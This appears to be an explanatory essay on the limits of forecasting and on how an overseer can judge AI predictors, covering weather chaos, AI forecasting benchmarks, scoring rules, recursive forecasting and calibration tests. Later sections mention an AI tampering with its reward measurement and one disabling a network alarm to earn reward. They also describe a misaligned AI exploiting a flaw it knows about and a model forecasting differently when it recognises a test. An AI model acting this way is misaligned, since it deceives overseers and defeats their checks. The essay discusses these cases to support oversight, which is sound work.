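In a chaotic system such as pinball, an error of size δ₀ in measuring the present grows to about δ₀e^(λ*t*) after a time *t*, where λ is the growth rate. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it is good for a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by ln 10 ÷ λ, or about 6.6 days. A forecaster whose initial error is 1% of what it can tolerate can predict about 13 days ahead. To predict 27 days ahead, it would need an initial error of 0.01% of that tolerance.

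How much a better measurement helps depends heavily on how quickly forecast errors double, and estimates of that doubling time for large-scale weather vary a lot. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites five days from an early atmospheric model in 1966, but reports about one day in a current AI model. A tenfold better measurement extends the forecast by almost 17 days if errors double every five days, but by little more than three if they double every day.

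The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a harsher case in 1969. Air moves on many scales at once, and errors grow faster on the smaller ones. An error in the position of a storm system might double in three days, while errors in its individual clouds double sooner. Small errors then spread to larger scales. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes gets rid of some errors, but those that remain are on a smaller scale and, in his example, grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and infinitely many of them would give

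7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Palmer's factor of one half is only an illustration. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, shows that the factor depends on how energy is distributed across scales. Let *k* be the number of waves per unit of distance, so a large *k* means a small scale, and let the energy of the motion at each *k* be proportional to *k*^(−*p*). The time an error takes to spread to the scale twice as large is then proportional to *k*^((*p*−3)/2). Each halving of the scale multiplies this time by 2^((*p*−3)/2), so the sum of the times over ever smaller scales is finite only if *p* is less than 3.

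Lorenz emphasized the case *p* = 5/3, where the factor is about 0.63 and Palmer's seven days would grow to 19 instead of 14. At *p* = 3, every halving would add the same amount of time, and the limit would disappear. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a 5/3 spectrum at the scale of weather systems. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the standard equations of fluid motion have the finite limit that Lorenz proposed.

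### Weather limits that have moved

Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at around two weeks. According to Vonich and Hakim, this figure was extrapolated from a 1966 estimate that forecast errors double every five days. Later experiments with better models raised the estimate of the limit to about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran the model from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each run with the weather that followed, and made repeated small adjustments to the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the dates, they used higher numerical precision and fitted up to 32 days of weather. Those runs stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days,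 and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim used the weather that later occurred to choose the starting state, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. They showed that some starting state, differing from the official one by about as much as typical measurement errors, leads GraphCast to roughly the right weather a month later. They take this as evidence that the atmosphere itself is predictable at least that far ahead on large scales.

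Two of Vonich and Hakim's results suggest caution. When they fed the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. They also applied the average adjustment to every date, which is the closest thing here to a correction made without knowing the outcome, and this reduced the error by 1–2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, and they leave open whether anyone could find those in real time.

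Hurricane forecasts have improved in real use. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that in a test on tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the usual pace, that improvement would have taken about a decade. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found that by September 2026 the model was predicting that season's storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that when Hurricane Isaias approached the American coast in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would come ashore in the western Florida Panhandle.

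DeepMind compared the models on the same storms, so better observation of those storms is unlikely to explain the extra day. Most of the gain probably came from correcting a lack of skill in the earlier models. The new model also works with data at a resolution of 28 kilometres, and a smaller version does well at 111 kilometres, although forecasters had believed that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail. DeepMind says it is an open research question why such coarse data is enough. Three days is still far short of two weeks, so these results don't contradict Lorenz.

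*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take around 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed a forecaster that searches the records for a day closely resembling today and then copies what happened next. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how one state leads to another, so the estimate described a limit of the search method rather than of the data.

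### Accurate models that may miss the growth of small errors

An AI model can forecast the weather well and still misrepresent how uncertainty grows. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting points, then repeated them with starting differences a thousand times smaller. These tiny differences grew very quickly at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

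Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the same behaviour in four newer models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one. On large scales, the forecasts spread apart realistically. They conclude that the models reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly, although their clearest evidence comes from one model. At a scale of around 400 kilometres, that model started with less than a tenth of the spread in the physics-based comparison, and its spread stayed smaller throughout. The other three started with about as much spread as that scale allows, so it had little room to grow. The evidence is also limited to runs that began on a single day in June 2021.

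Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no rapid growth of small errors. The version with one-hour steps showed roughly that kind of growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks given all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the rapid growth, but their forecasts were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on coarse data. A model trained on coarse data seems to learn the average effect of small motions without picking up the errors they cause.

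This weakens the case for a 33-day horizon. If small errors grow too slowly in GraphCast, it will be easier to find a starting state that keeps its forecast close to the observed weather, however fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that their runs matched real weather, not just another run of the same model, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on larger scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that an AI model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one. The two-week limit now looks less secure, but there is no good reason yet to replace it with a month.

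An overseer could be misled by using such a model to estimate how uncertain the future is. If the overseer runs the model from a hundred slightly different starting points and the results agree, the future may be predictable, or the model may be damping differences that would grow in reality.

### Randomness with a floor that physics supports

The weather limits depend on models that might be wrong. A quantum physics experiment called a Bell test supports a much firmer lower limit on uncertainty. In each round, a source sends one of two entangled photons to each of two stations. Each station chooses one of two measurement settings at random and gets one of two results, so there are four combinations of settings. A round counts as a win if the results match under three of the combinations or differ under the fourth.

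Suppose the results for every setting were fixed in advance, as *a*₁ and *a*₂ at one station and *b*₁ and *b*₂ at the other. Winning under all four combinations would require *a*₁ = *b*₁, *a*₁ = *b*₂, *a*₂ = *b*₁ and *a*₂ ≠ *b*₂. This is impossible because the three equalities make all four results the same. With results fixed in advance, the stations can therefore win at most 75% of rounds on average. Quantum theory allows about 85%. If the stations reliably win more than 75% and no signal can pass between them during a round, nobody could have predicted all the results, no matter how much data or computing power they had.

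The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Colorado Boulder have turned this experiment into a public source of random numbers, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon. Gautam Kavuri and colleagues describe it in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024). Each successful run produces 512 random bits, and Nature Asia reports that 7,434 of 7,454 runs over 40 days succeeded. Light takes about 0.37 microseconds to cross the 110 metres between the two stations.

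No forecaster can predict these numbers noticeably better than by giving every bit a 50% chance of being 1. The expected loss of that forecast is 512 bits, all of it irreducible. Skill reduces the expected loss by practically nothing here, compared with 0.278 bits in the vaccine example.

Even this floor rests on three assumptions. Nothing can carry information between the stations faster than light. The choice of settings must be independent of whatever determines how the photons behave. The equipment must also not leak its results before they are published. NIST (2018) described an earlier version of the method that worked even if the settings were public, as long as the experiment was physically isolated from customers and hackers. A determinist can still reject the second assumption and hold that something in the distant past fixed both the settings and the photons' behavior, but the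 dispute is then about one identifiable claim. Nobody can write a comparably short list of assumptions for a floor on the uncertainty in forecasts of next winter's flu.

### How an overseer can estimate a floor

An overseer cannot calculate the conditional entropy of next winter's strain directly, because it does not know the best possible forecast. But every forecaster's expected loss equals that entropy, the floor, plus a skill gap that is never negative. A forecaster's average loss over a long record therefore estimates an upper bound on the floor. If a forecaster averages 0.85 bits, the floor is probably no higher than that, but the overseer cannot tell from the record how much lower it is, because the gap is unknown.

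Even the upper estimate requires many years of forecasts. In the table above, the forecaster at 80% beats the one at 60% by an average of 0.132 bits a year, but luck moves the difference in any one winter by about 0.57 bits either way. It would take more than 70 winters for the average difference to be twice its likely error. An overseer can shorten the wait by pooling many questions, such as those about different virus groups and countries, provided they are similar and do not all depend on the same events.

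Statisticians can also estimate forecastability from past data without building a forecasting model. A common method measures how tightly outcomes cluster when the evidence was nearly the same. As a check, they shuffle the outcomes at random and see whether the apparent connection disappears. Catt reports that in tests on more than 42,000 series, those with higher estimated forecastability generally had lower forecast errors. But he considers the method most practical when the evidence is no more than three recent values and there are at least 200 observations. With one flu season a year, 200 observations would require two centuries of records. Reducing thousands of virus sequences to three numbers would also discard information, so the result would again be an upper estimate of the floor for anyone who has the sequences.

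Experiments with the forecasters are often more informative. An overseer can add a new source of data and see whether the losses fall. It can also give the same data to forecasters with very different methods. If they all end up with the same average loss, a floor becomes more plausible, though they may all be missing the same thing. A causal explanation of what is missing adds more support. For the strain, a good explanation is that some of the mutations that matter have not happened yet. This makes it likely that the floor is above zero, but does not establish whether it is 0.7 bits or 0.3.

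A plateau in accuracy is weaker evidence of irreducible uncertainty than it looks. Forecasters may stop improving because they have removed all the uncertainty that any forecaster could, but also because they all use the same inadequate method or have overlooked the same variable. Before neural networks, searching old weather maps for a matching day gave poor forecasts, which someone could have mistaken for proof that past data contain too little information.

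Forecasters' loss can stop falling even when a better forecaster could remove all the remaining uncertainty. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a program that computes a long string of binary digits from a short secret number, called the seed. Forecasters who know the program but not the seed might lose 1 bit on every digit for years, just as they would with the numbers from the Colorado beacon. But a long enough stretch of digits usually fits only one seed, so the forecasters already have the information needed to predict the rest. If someone finds a fast way to recover the seed, the loss will suddenly drop from 1 bit per digit to zero.

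## Testing whether a predictor can be trusted

An overseer that cannot calculate the floor could still rely on a predictor if it has reason to think the predictor comes close to that floor. People who expect good predictors to solve most of the problem can now cite AI systems that forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. If such a system gives strain A a 70% chance in February, the overseer has to decide how far the system's record supports that number. The record may come from easier or different kinds of questions, and a forecaster can pass some tests without knowing anything.

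### The Brier score and what an average hides

Most contests for AI forecasters use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the quadratic score from the vaccine shortage example, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives strain A a 70% chance of spreading scores 0.09 if strain A spreads and 0.49 if strain B does. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

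Like log loss, the expected Brier score splits into a floor and a skill gap. If the best possible forecast is *p* and the forecaster announces *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term depends on the question, not the forecaster. A perfect forecaster averages about 0.02 on events with a probability of 2%, but 0.25 on coin tosses. A low score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy.

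An average score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a predictor answers 1,000 questions. On 950 routine ones it gives a 2% chance, which is exactly right. The other 50 are about whether an ambitious government plan will fail, and it gives each a 5% chance when 40% of such plans fail. Its average score is 0.037. If it had been exactly right about the plans too, the average would have been 0.031. An overseer looking at the average would hardly notice the difference, although the predictor understates the risk of the plans eightfold.

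Errors about small probabilities barely affect the Brier score. If a plan has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a predictor that says 0% scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one that says 1%. Under log loss, predicting 0% brings an infinite penalty the first time a disaster happens. The difference matters for a guardrail that blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds a low threshold.

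Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a case where the choice of score reverses the ranking of models. They had about 30 language models forecast a range of possible values, including a level that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. On US measles data from before the vaccine (1,339 seasons in individual states), the more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. Those models extrapolated the early growth of an outbreak too far, so their upper estimates were much too high in ordinary seasons. A Brier score for a single yes-or-no threshold did not show the problem.

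In one test on Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its forecast still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues found no such reversal for influenza, where cases grow less explosively, so their result is not a direct warning about the vaccine plan. But it does mean an overseer who needs to know how many hospital beds to prepare should not choose a predictor by its record on yes-or-no questions.

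### The record in 2026

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's ForecastBench draws half of its questions from data series such as stock prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every model, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters.

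The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer,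 but its objection about the date is sound.

Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems forecast independently or mostly repeat the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of entries. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so supplying them to the AI systems does not make the comparison unfair. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The leading systems may depend on prices much less, because they use search tools and other aids that the baseline models lack. An overseer still has reason to ask how much a system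 depends on prices, because most of the plans it has to judge have no prediction market.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the dated baseline by giving people and AI the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 AI forecasting bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of ten bots, which it chose by their results on the other questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

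*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead shrank to 0.26 points in the summer season (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This does not mean there is a 94% probability that they are equally good. The spring result, for example, was compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot in the summer. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind.

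Other evidence supports this. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to everyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The best AI systems are therefore probably about as good as the best human forecasters at public questions that resolve within a few months. Predicting which flu strain will spread is roughly this kind of question, so a 70% forecast from one of these systems deserves about as much weight as one from an excellent human forecaster. But a system could match people and still not be close to the floor.

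### Asking what happens if the plan goes ahead

An ordinary forecast gives the probability that hospitals will overflow next winter, but an overseer needs to know how approving the plan would change that probability. A *conditional* forecast, P(*Y* | *X*), gives the probability of an outcome *Y* in cases where *X* happens, while a *causal* forecast, P(*Y* | do(*X*)), gives the probability of *Y* if someone makes *X* happen. *Y* can be more likely in cases where *X* happens even when making *X* happen would make *Y* less likely.

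Suppose the overseer is considering a second vaccine order, for strain B. Half of all Februaries look alarming, and in those years governments place a second order 80% of the time, compared with 20% in calm years. The second order always helps:

| | Hospitals overflow with one order | Hospitals overflow with two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming years | 50% | 40% |
| Calm years | 10% | 5% |
| Years in which governments chose this | 18% | 33% |
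| All years, if governments always did this | 30% | 22.5% |

The third row gives the conditional forecasts. Hospitals overflow more often after a second order, because governments place one mainly in alarming years. In the causal forecasts, in the last row, a second order reduces the risk by a quarter. A predictor rewarded for accuracy on the question "If the government places a second order, will hospitals overflow?" will learn to answer 33%. An overseer who compares that with 18% will reject a plan that works.

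The overseer gets the causal figures by comparing alarming years only with other alarming years, and calm years with calm ones, then averaging over both. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that researchers want AI to do the same with many more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a variable that influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, if officials had private reports about the virus and no variable captured them, the comparison would still be misleading.

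The evidence is weaker for conditional questions than for ordinary ones. Alexander says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The experts he talked to thought that AI was improving but still behind the best superforecasters. The overseer also has few chances to check conditional predictions against real events, because they either approve the plan or reject it and never see the alternative.

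Computer games don't have this problem, because anyone can replay them from a saved position. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities and fight wars. Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about turns 90 to 270. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as giving a civilization 500 extra gold, and let the computer play on. They compare forecasts made with and without knowledge of the change against what happened in the changed game.

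All nine models tested forecast the changed games somewhat better when they knew about the change, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.062. But in a further test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without any condition, 0.165 with a meaningless one, and 0.360 when the condition was a real change of government. The last score is worse than answering 50% every time would give, and it is hard to reconcile with the average gains. Lee and colleagues present these experiments as demonstrations rather than a full benchmark. The game's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas people may respond to a new policy in ways nobody has seen before.

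Replays could also show how much of a forecaster's error is irreducible. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same saved game many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. If strain B won in 30% of replays of a simulated epidemic, a forecast of 30% would be right, and the overseer would not have to judge it from the outcome of a single winter.

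### The 5% forecast before the Riemann proof

In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In November, AI was used to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers.

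A 5% forecast for an event that then happens scores badly, with a Brier score of 0.90 and a log loss of 4.32 bits. Yet a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty independent forecasts of 5% has a 64% chance of at least one such miss.

What an overseer should conclude depends on the alternative it has in mind. Suppose it was 90% sure that 5% was the best forecast the evidence allowed, and thought there was a 10% chance that the best forecast was really 50%. The proof was ten times as likely under the second possibility. By Bayes' rule, its probability rises from 10% to

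(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 53%.

If the alternative hypothesis were that the best forecast was 10%, the same calculation would raise that hypothesis's probability only from 10% to 18%. One miss can therefore be strong evidence that a forecaster was far off, but it is only weak evidence that the forecaster was slightly off.

A better sign of poor skill is a series of errors in the same direction. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is much harder to put down to luck. However, people who compile lists of failed forecasts tend to leave out events that were rated unlikely and did not happen. The errors may also share a cause. If AI improves unexpectedly fast in one year, dozens of forecasts can miss together, and counting each as separate evidence would exaggerate the case.

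Missing information could also explain part of the error. Whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by December depended on how well AI systems would do at mathematics. Someone at an AI company who had seen an unreleased model work might reasonably have given a higher probability. Outside forecasters should be compared with other people who had the same public evidence.

The miss is relevant to plans that depend on the pace of research, such as one that assumes nobody will find a faster way to make vaccine by summer. It is no reason to distrust the same systems' forecasts about influenza, which may be good.

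### Recursive forecasting for outcomes years away

Many plans take years to succeed or fail, which is too long to wait before scoring a prediction. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that developers can quickly reward a model for accuracy only if the event resolves soon. For more distant events, they have to reward answers that look good to a grader. A model that optimises only for quick rewards may then forecast the next month accurately but give polished, unreliable answers about the next year, even if it could do better.

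The proposal replaces one long forecast with a chain of short ones. Suppose the AI recommends that the government build a vaccine factory, and the overseer wants to know whether the factory will be running in four years.

1. This year, the model predicts what it will forecast next year.
2. A year later, it makes a new forecast, again aimed at what it will say the following year. The developers reward the first forecast according to how close it was to this one.
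3. They repeat this every year.
4. In the last year, the model forecasts the outcome itself, and the developers score that forecast on whether the factory is running.

Redwood Research compares the method to temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train AI on delayed outcomes. Its update rule is

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the forecast in the current situation *s*, and *V*(*s*′) is the forecast in the next one. The learning rate α controls how far each error moves the model. The immediate reward *r* is 0, because nothing resolves along the way, and the discount factor γ is 1, because a later result counts in full. Each update therefore moves the forecast part of the way towards the next one. With α set to 0.1, a chain might run like this:

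| Year | Forecast | Target | Error | Estimate after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% (forecast in year 2) | −10 points | 59% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% (forecast in year 3) | +20 points | 52% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% (forecast in year 4) | +20 points | 72% |
| 4 | 90% | 100% (the factory runs) | +10 points | 91% |

The updates cannot change forecasts that the overseer has already used. They change what the model would say in similar situations later.

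The argument for expecting honest forecasts starts with the last one and works backwards. In year 4, the model does best by stating its real probability, because that forecast is scored against what actually happens. In year 3, it has to predict the honest year 4 forecast. If it assigns equal probability to that forecast being 90% or 50%, its best answer under a squared-error score is the average, 70%, which is also its real probability that the factory will run. The same reasoning applies in year 2 and then in year 1.

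The chain of predictions must end with a score based on the actual outcome. Otherwise, the model could say 60% every year and never be marked wrong, whatever happened to the factory. The method also fails if the AI can tamper with the final measurement or expects someone else to control its rewards by then. Redwood Research therefore recommends it mainly for events that resolve well before any possible AI takeover. The model must also believe that developers will score it this way.

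Forecasts that influence their own outcome are a problem here, as elsewhere. A published forecast that the factory will fail could scare off its investors, making failure more likely. Training another AI to make the forecasts come out well is also dangerous, because that AI may learn to corrupt the measurements.

Bias can build up along the chain. Suppose the unbiased forecast is 60%, but the predictor adds 5 points each year and predicts that its later versions will do the same. In year 4 its forecast is 65%. In year 3 it predicts that 65% forecast and adds another 5 points, giving 70%, and in year 1 its forecast is 80%. Redwood Research calculates that in a simple model the bias grows linearly like this under the Brier score but exponentially under a log score.

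Training should correct such a bias, since each step produces a visible error. For a single four-year plan, though, the correction comes too late, because the overseer must decide with only the first forecast. To know whether to trust that forecast, it would need a record of completed chains on similar questions. Even a perfect chain does not remove the irreducible uncertainty.

### Consistency checks that need no outcome

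An overseer can test a predictor before any outcome is known by checking whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. One check uses a rule that recursive forecasting also relies on, which is that a good forecaster cannot expect its next revision to go up rather than down. If it did, it would already have raised its forecast. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this rule to look for entrenched beliefs in language models, by measuring whether the initial forecast predicts the direction of the revision. If forecasts above 50% tend to rise after further thought and those below 50% tend to fall, the model is probably reinforcing its first opinion rather than responding to evidence.

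Other checks compare forecasts made at the same time. If a predictor gives strain B a 30% chance of spreading, and hospitals a 50% chance of overflowing if it does, it must give a 15% chance to both happening. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such rules. Violations of the rule in this example had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms, so less consistent models were also less accurate. Some other rules predicted accuracy poorly. Violations of the simplest, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles.

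People who bet on their own forecasts can lose money if those forecasts are inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the guaranteed profit per unit staked that a bettor could make by trading at a model's stated probabilities. In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two non-overlapping ranges of a stock's return, but assigned 81.67% to the combined range instead of 78.33%. By betting a third of a unit on each small range and a third against the combined one, a bettor would gain about 0.011 units whatever the stock did.

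Across 15 models, this guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. The more consistent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But irrelevant details in a question could make a model's forecasts ten times less consistent, and adding a news headline about the company also made them less consistent. An overseer should therefore run the checks on questions worded like the ones it will ask. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found persistent inconsistencies in three of seven leading models, and models that reasoned longer were no more consistent.

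These checks are much better at exposing a bad predictor than at identifying a good one. A predictor that always gives a probability of 50% passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, and one that never revises its forecasts passes the revision check. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of a single absurd outcome can be perfectly consistent.

Forcing forecasts to be consistent does not reliably make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. Its answers became more consistent with the rules it was built to satisfy, but not reliably more consistent with other rules or more accurate about real outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) explains that a simple adjustment may make a good forecast less accurate while correcting a bad one. Suppose a predictor gives strain A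 70% and, asked separately, gives strain B 40%, when the two should add up to 100%. Lowering each by 5 points removes the contradiction, but if 70% was the best possible forecast for strain A, the adjustment has made it worse. The paper proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning behind the two answers, which an overseer can also do when it finds a contradiction.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

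Statisticians and economists have shown that a forecaster can achieve calibration, and pass many other tests, without knowing anything about what it is forecasting. A long record of calibrated forecasts therefore doesn't prove knowledge, even though it looks like stronger proof than consistency.

In 1985, David Oakes proved that no deterministic method of turning past outcomes into forecasts can stay calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. The difficulty is the same as in Ismael's box. If an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, every forecast is too low or too high.

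In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can choose its forecasts partly at random in a way that will almost certainly make them close to calibrated in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes. This holds as long as the outcome doesn't depend on the latest random draw.

A simple version of the method restricts forecasts to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each value, the forecaster records whether the event has happened more or less often than that value implies. A forecast of 0% can never have been too high, and one of 100% can never have been too low. So unless some value in between has been accurate so far, there must be two neighbouring values, such as 40% and 50%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds based on how inaccurate each has been. If the event happens, a forecast of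 50% improves the record for that value, while a forecast of 40% makes its record worse. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the gains and losses nearly cancel on average, so the errors per forecast shrink to about the distance between neighbouring values.

This procedure requires only a list of past outcomes. The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about viruses, or even what the event is.

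In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration. They considered tests that judge a forecaster only by its past forecasts and the outcomes that followed. If such a test would rarely fail a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it with high probability.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Suppose the test passes a true expert 95% of the time. A forecaster who knew which process nature had chosen, even one chosen at random, could pass at the same rate by reporting the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem from game theory, a player who can randomize does about as well in such games moving first as moving second. Some single randomized forecasting strategy must therefore pass about 95% of the time against every process nature could choose, and a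 forecaster who knows nothing about the process can use it.

These results describe worst cases and are less alarming in practice than they sound. Forecasting an influenza strain doesn't cause the virus to mutate in a way that makes the forecast wrong, so Oakes's result does not stop an informed forecaster from being calibrated about strains. The result is more relevant when people react to a forecast, as in the earlier vaccination example. The 2008 theorem shows only that a strategy for passing a test exists, and finding it may be very hard if the test is complicated.

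An overseer should still not certify a predictor just because it passed a calibration test, especially if developers trained it to pass. Comparing forecasters on the same questions is safer. If the two strains are equally common in the long run and the ignorant forecaster says about 50% every February, its average Brier score is about 0.25. A forecaster who can justifiably give one strain an 80% chance each year averages a better 0.16. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that when one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can use their forecasts and the outcomes to identify that forecaster. This is a reason to prefer contests like those of Metaculus to a fixed pass mark, although winning doesn't prove that a forecaster is informed, because both contestants could be ignorant.

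Olszewski and Sandroni also found tests that ignorant forecasters cannot be sure of passing. These tests have to use forecasts that depend on evidence nobody has seen yet, such as what the forecaster would say next month if a new variant appeared in Australia. A person could hardly write down a forecast for every possible sequence of events, but an overseer can keep a frozen copy of an AI predictor and run it on any number of invented scenarios. The results are useful only if the copy forecasts in these scenarios as it would in real ones, and a model that can recognise a test may forecast differently.

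## Telling chance from a flaw the AI knew about

Even a predictor that comes close to the floor may leave the overseer with a 30% chance that strain B spreads. People who worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend, have less reason to fear this risk than the potency problem. An AI that cannot tell which strain will spread cannot pick strain A in order to leave a country unprotected, but the AI knows about the potency problem and may be counting on it.

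To choose a plan *because* it will cause some harm, an AI must already have information that connects the plan to the harm. By the partition argument, the AI has to make the same choice in February whichever strain is going to spread. If an overseer had all of the AI's information and could reason with it equally well, any harm that surprised the overseer would have surprised the AI too, so it would be an accident, even if it were terrible. On this view, an overseer needs to know what the AI knows but doesn't need to predict what will happen.

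### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano calls this requirement informed oversight. The overseer must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Suppose a person rewards an AI whenever their computer network seems free of attacks. The AI looks for actions that will lead the person to conclude that no attack happened, such as disabling the alarm. Seeing the same data as the AI may not help the person, because a human can understand almost nothing from the raw bits crossing a network, while the AI may have learned in training to recognise what those bits do.

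The overseer does not have to understand every detail of how the AI works. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, a standard way to fit a simple formula to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing the formula by hand, but the resulting formula probably contains no knowledge that the user lacks.

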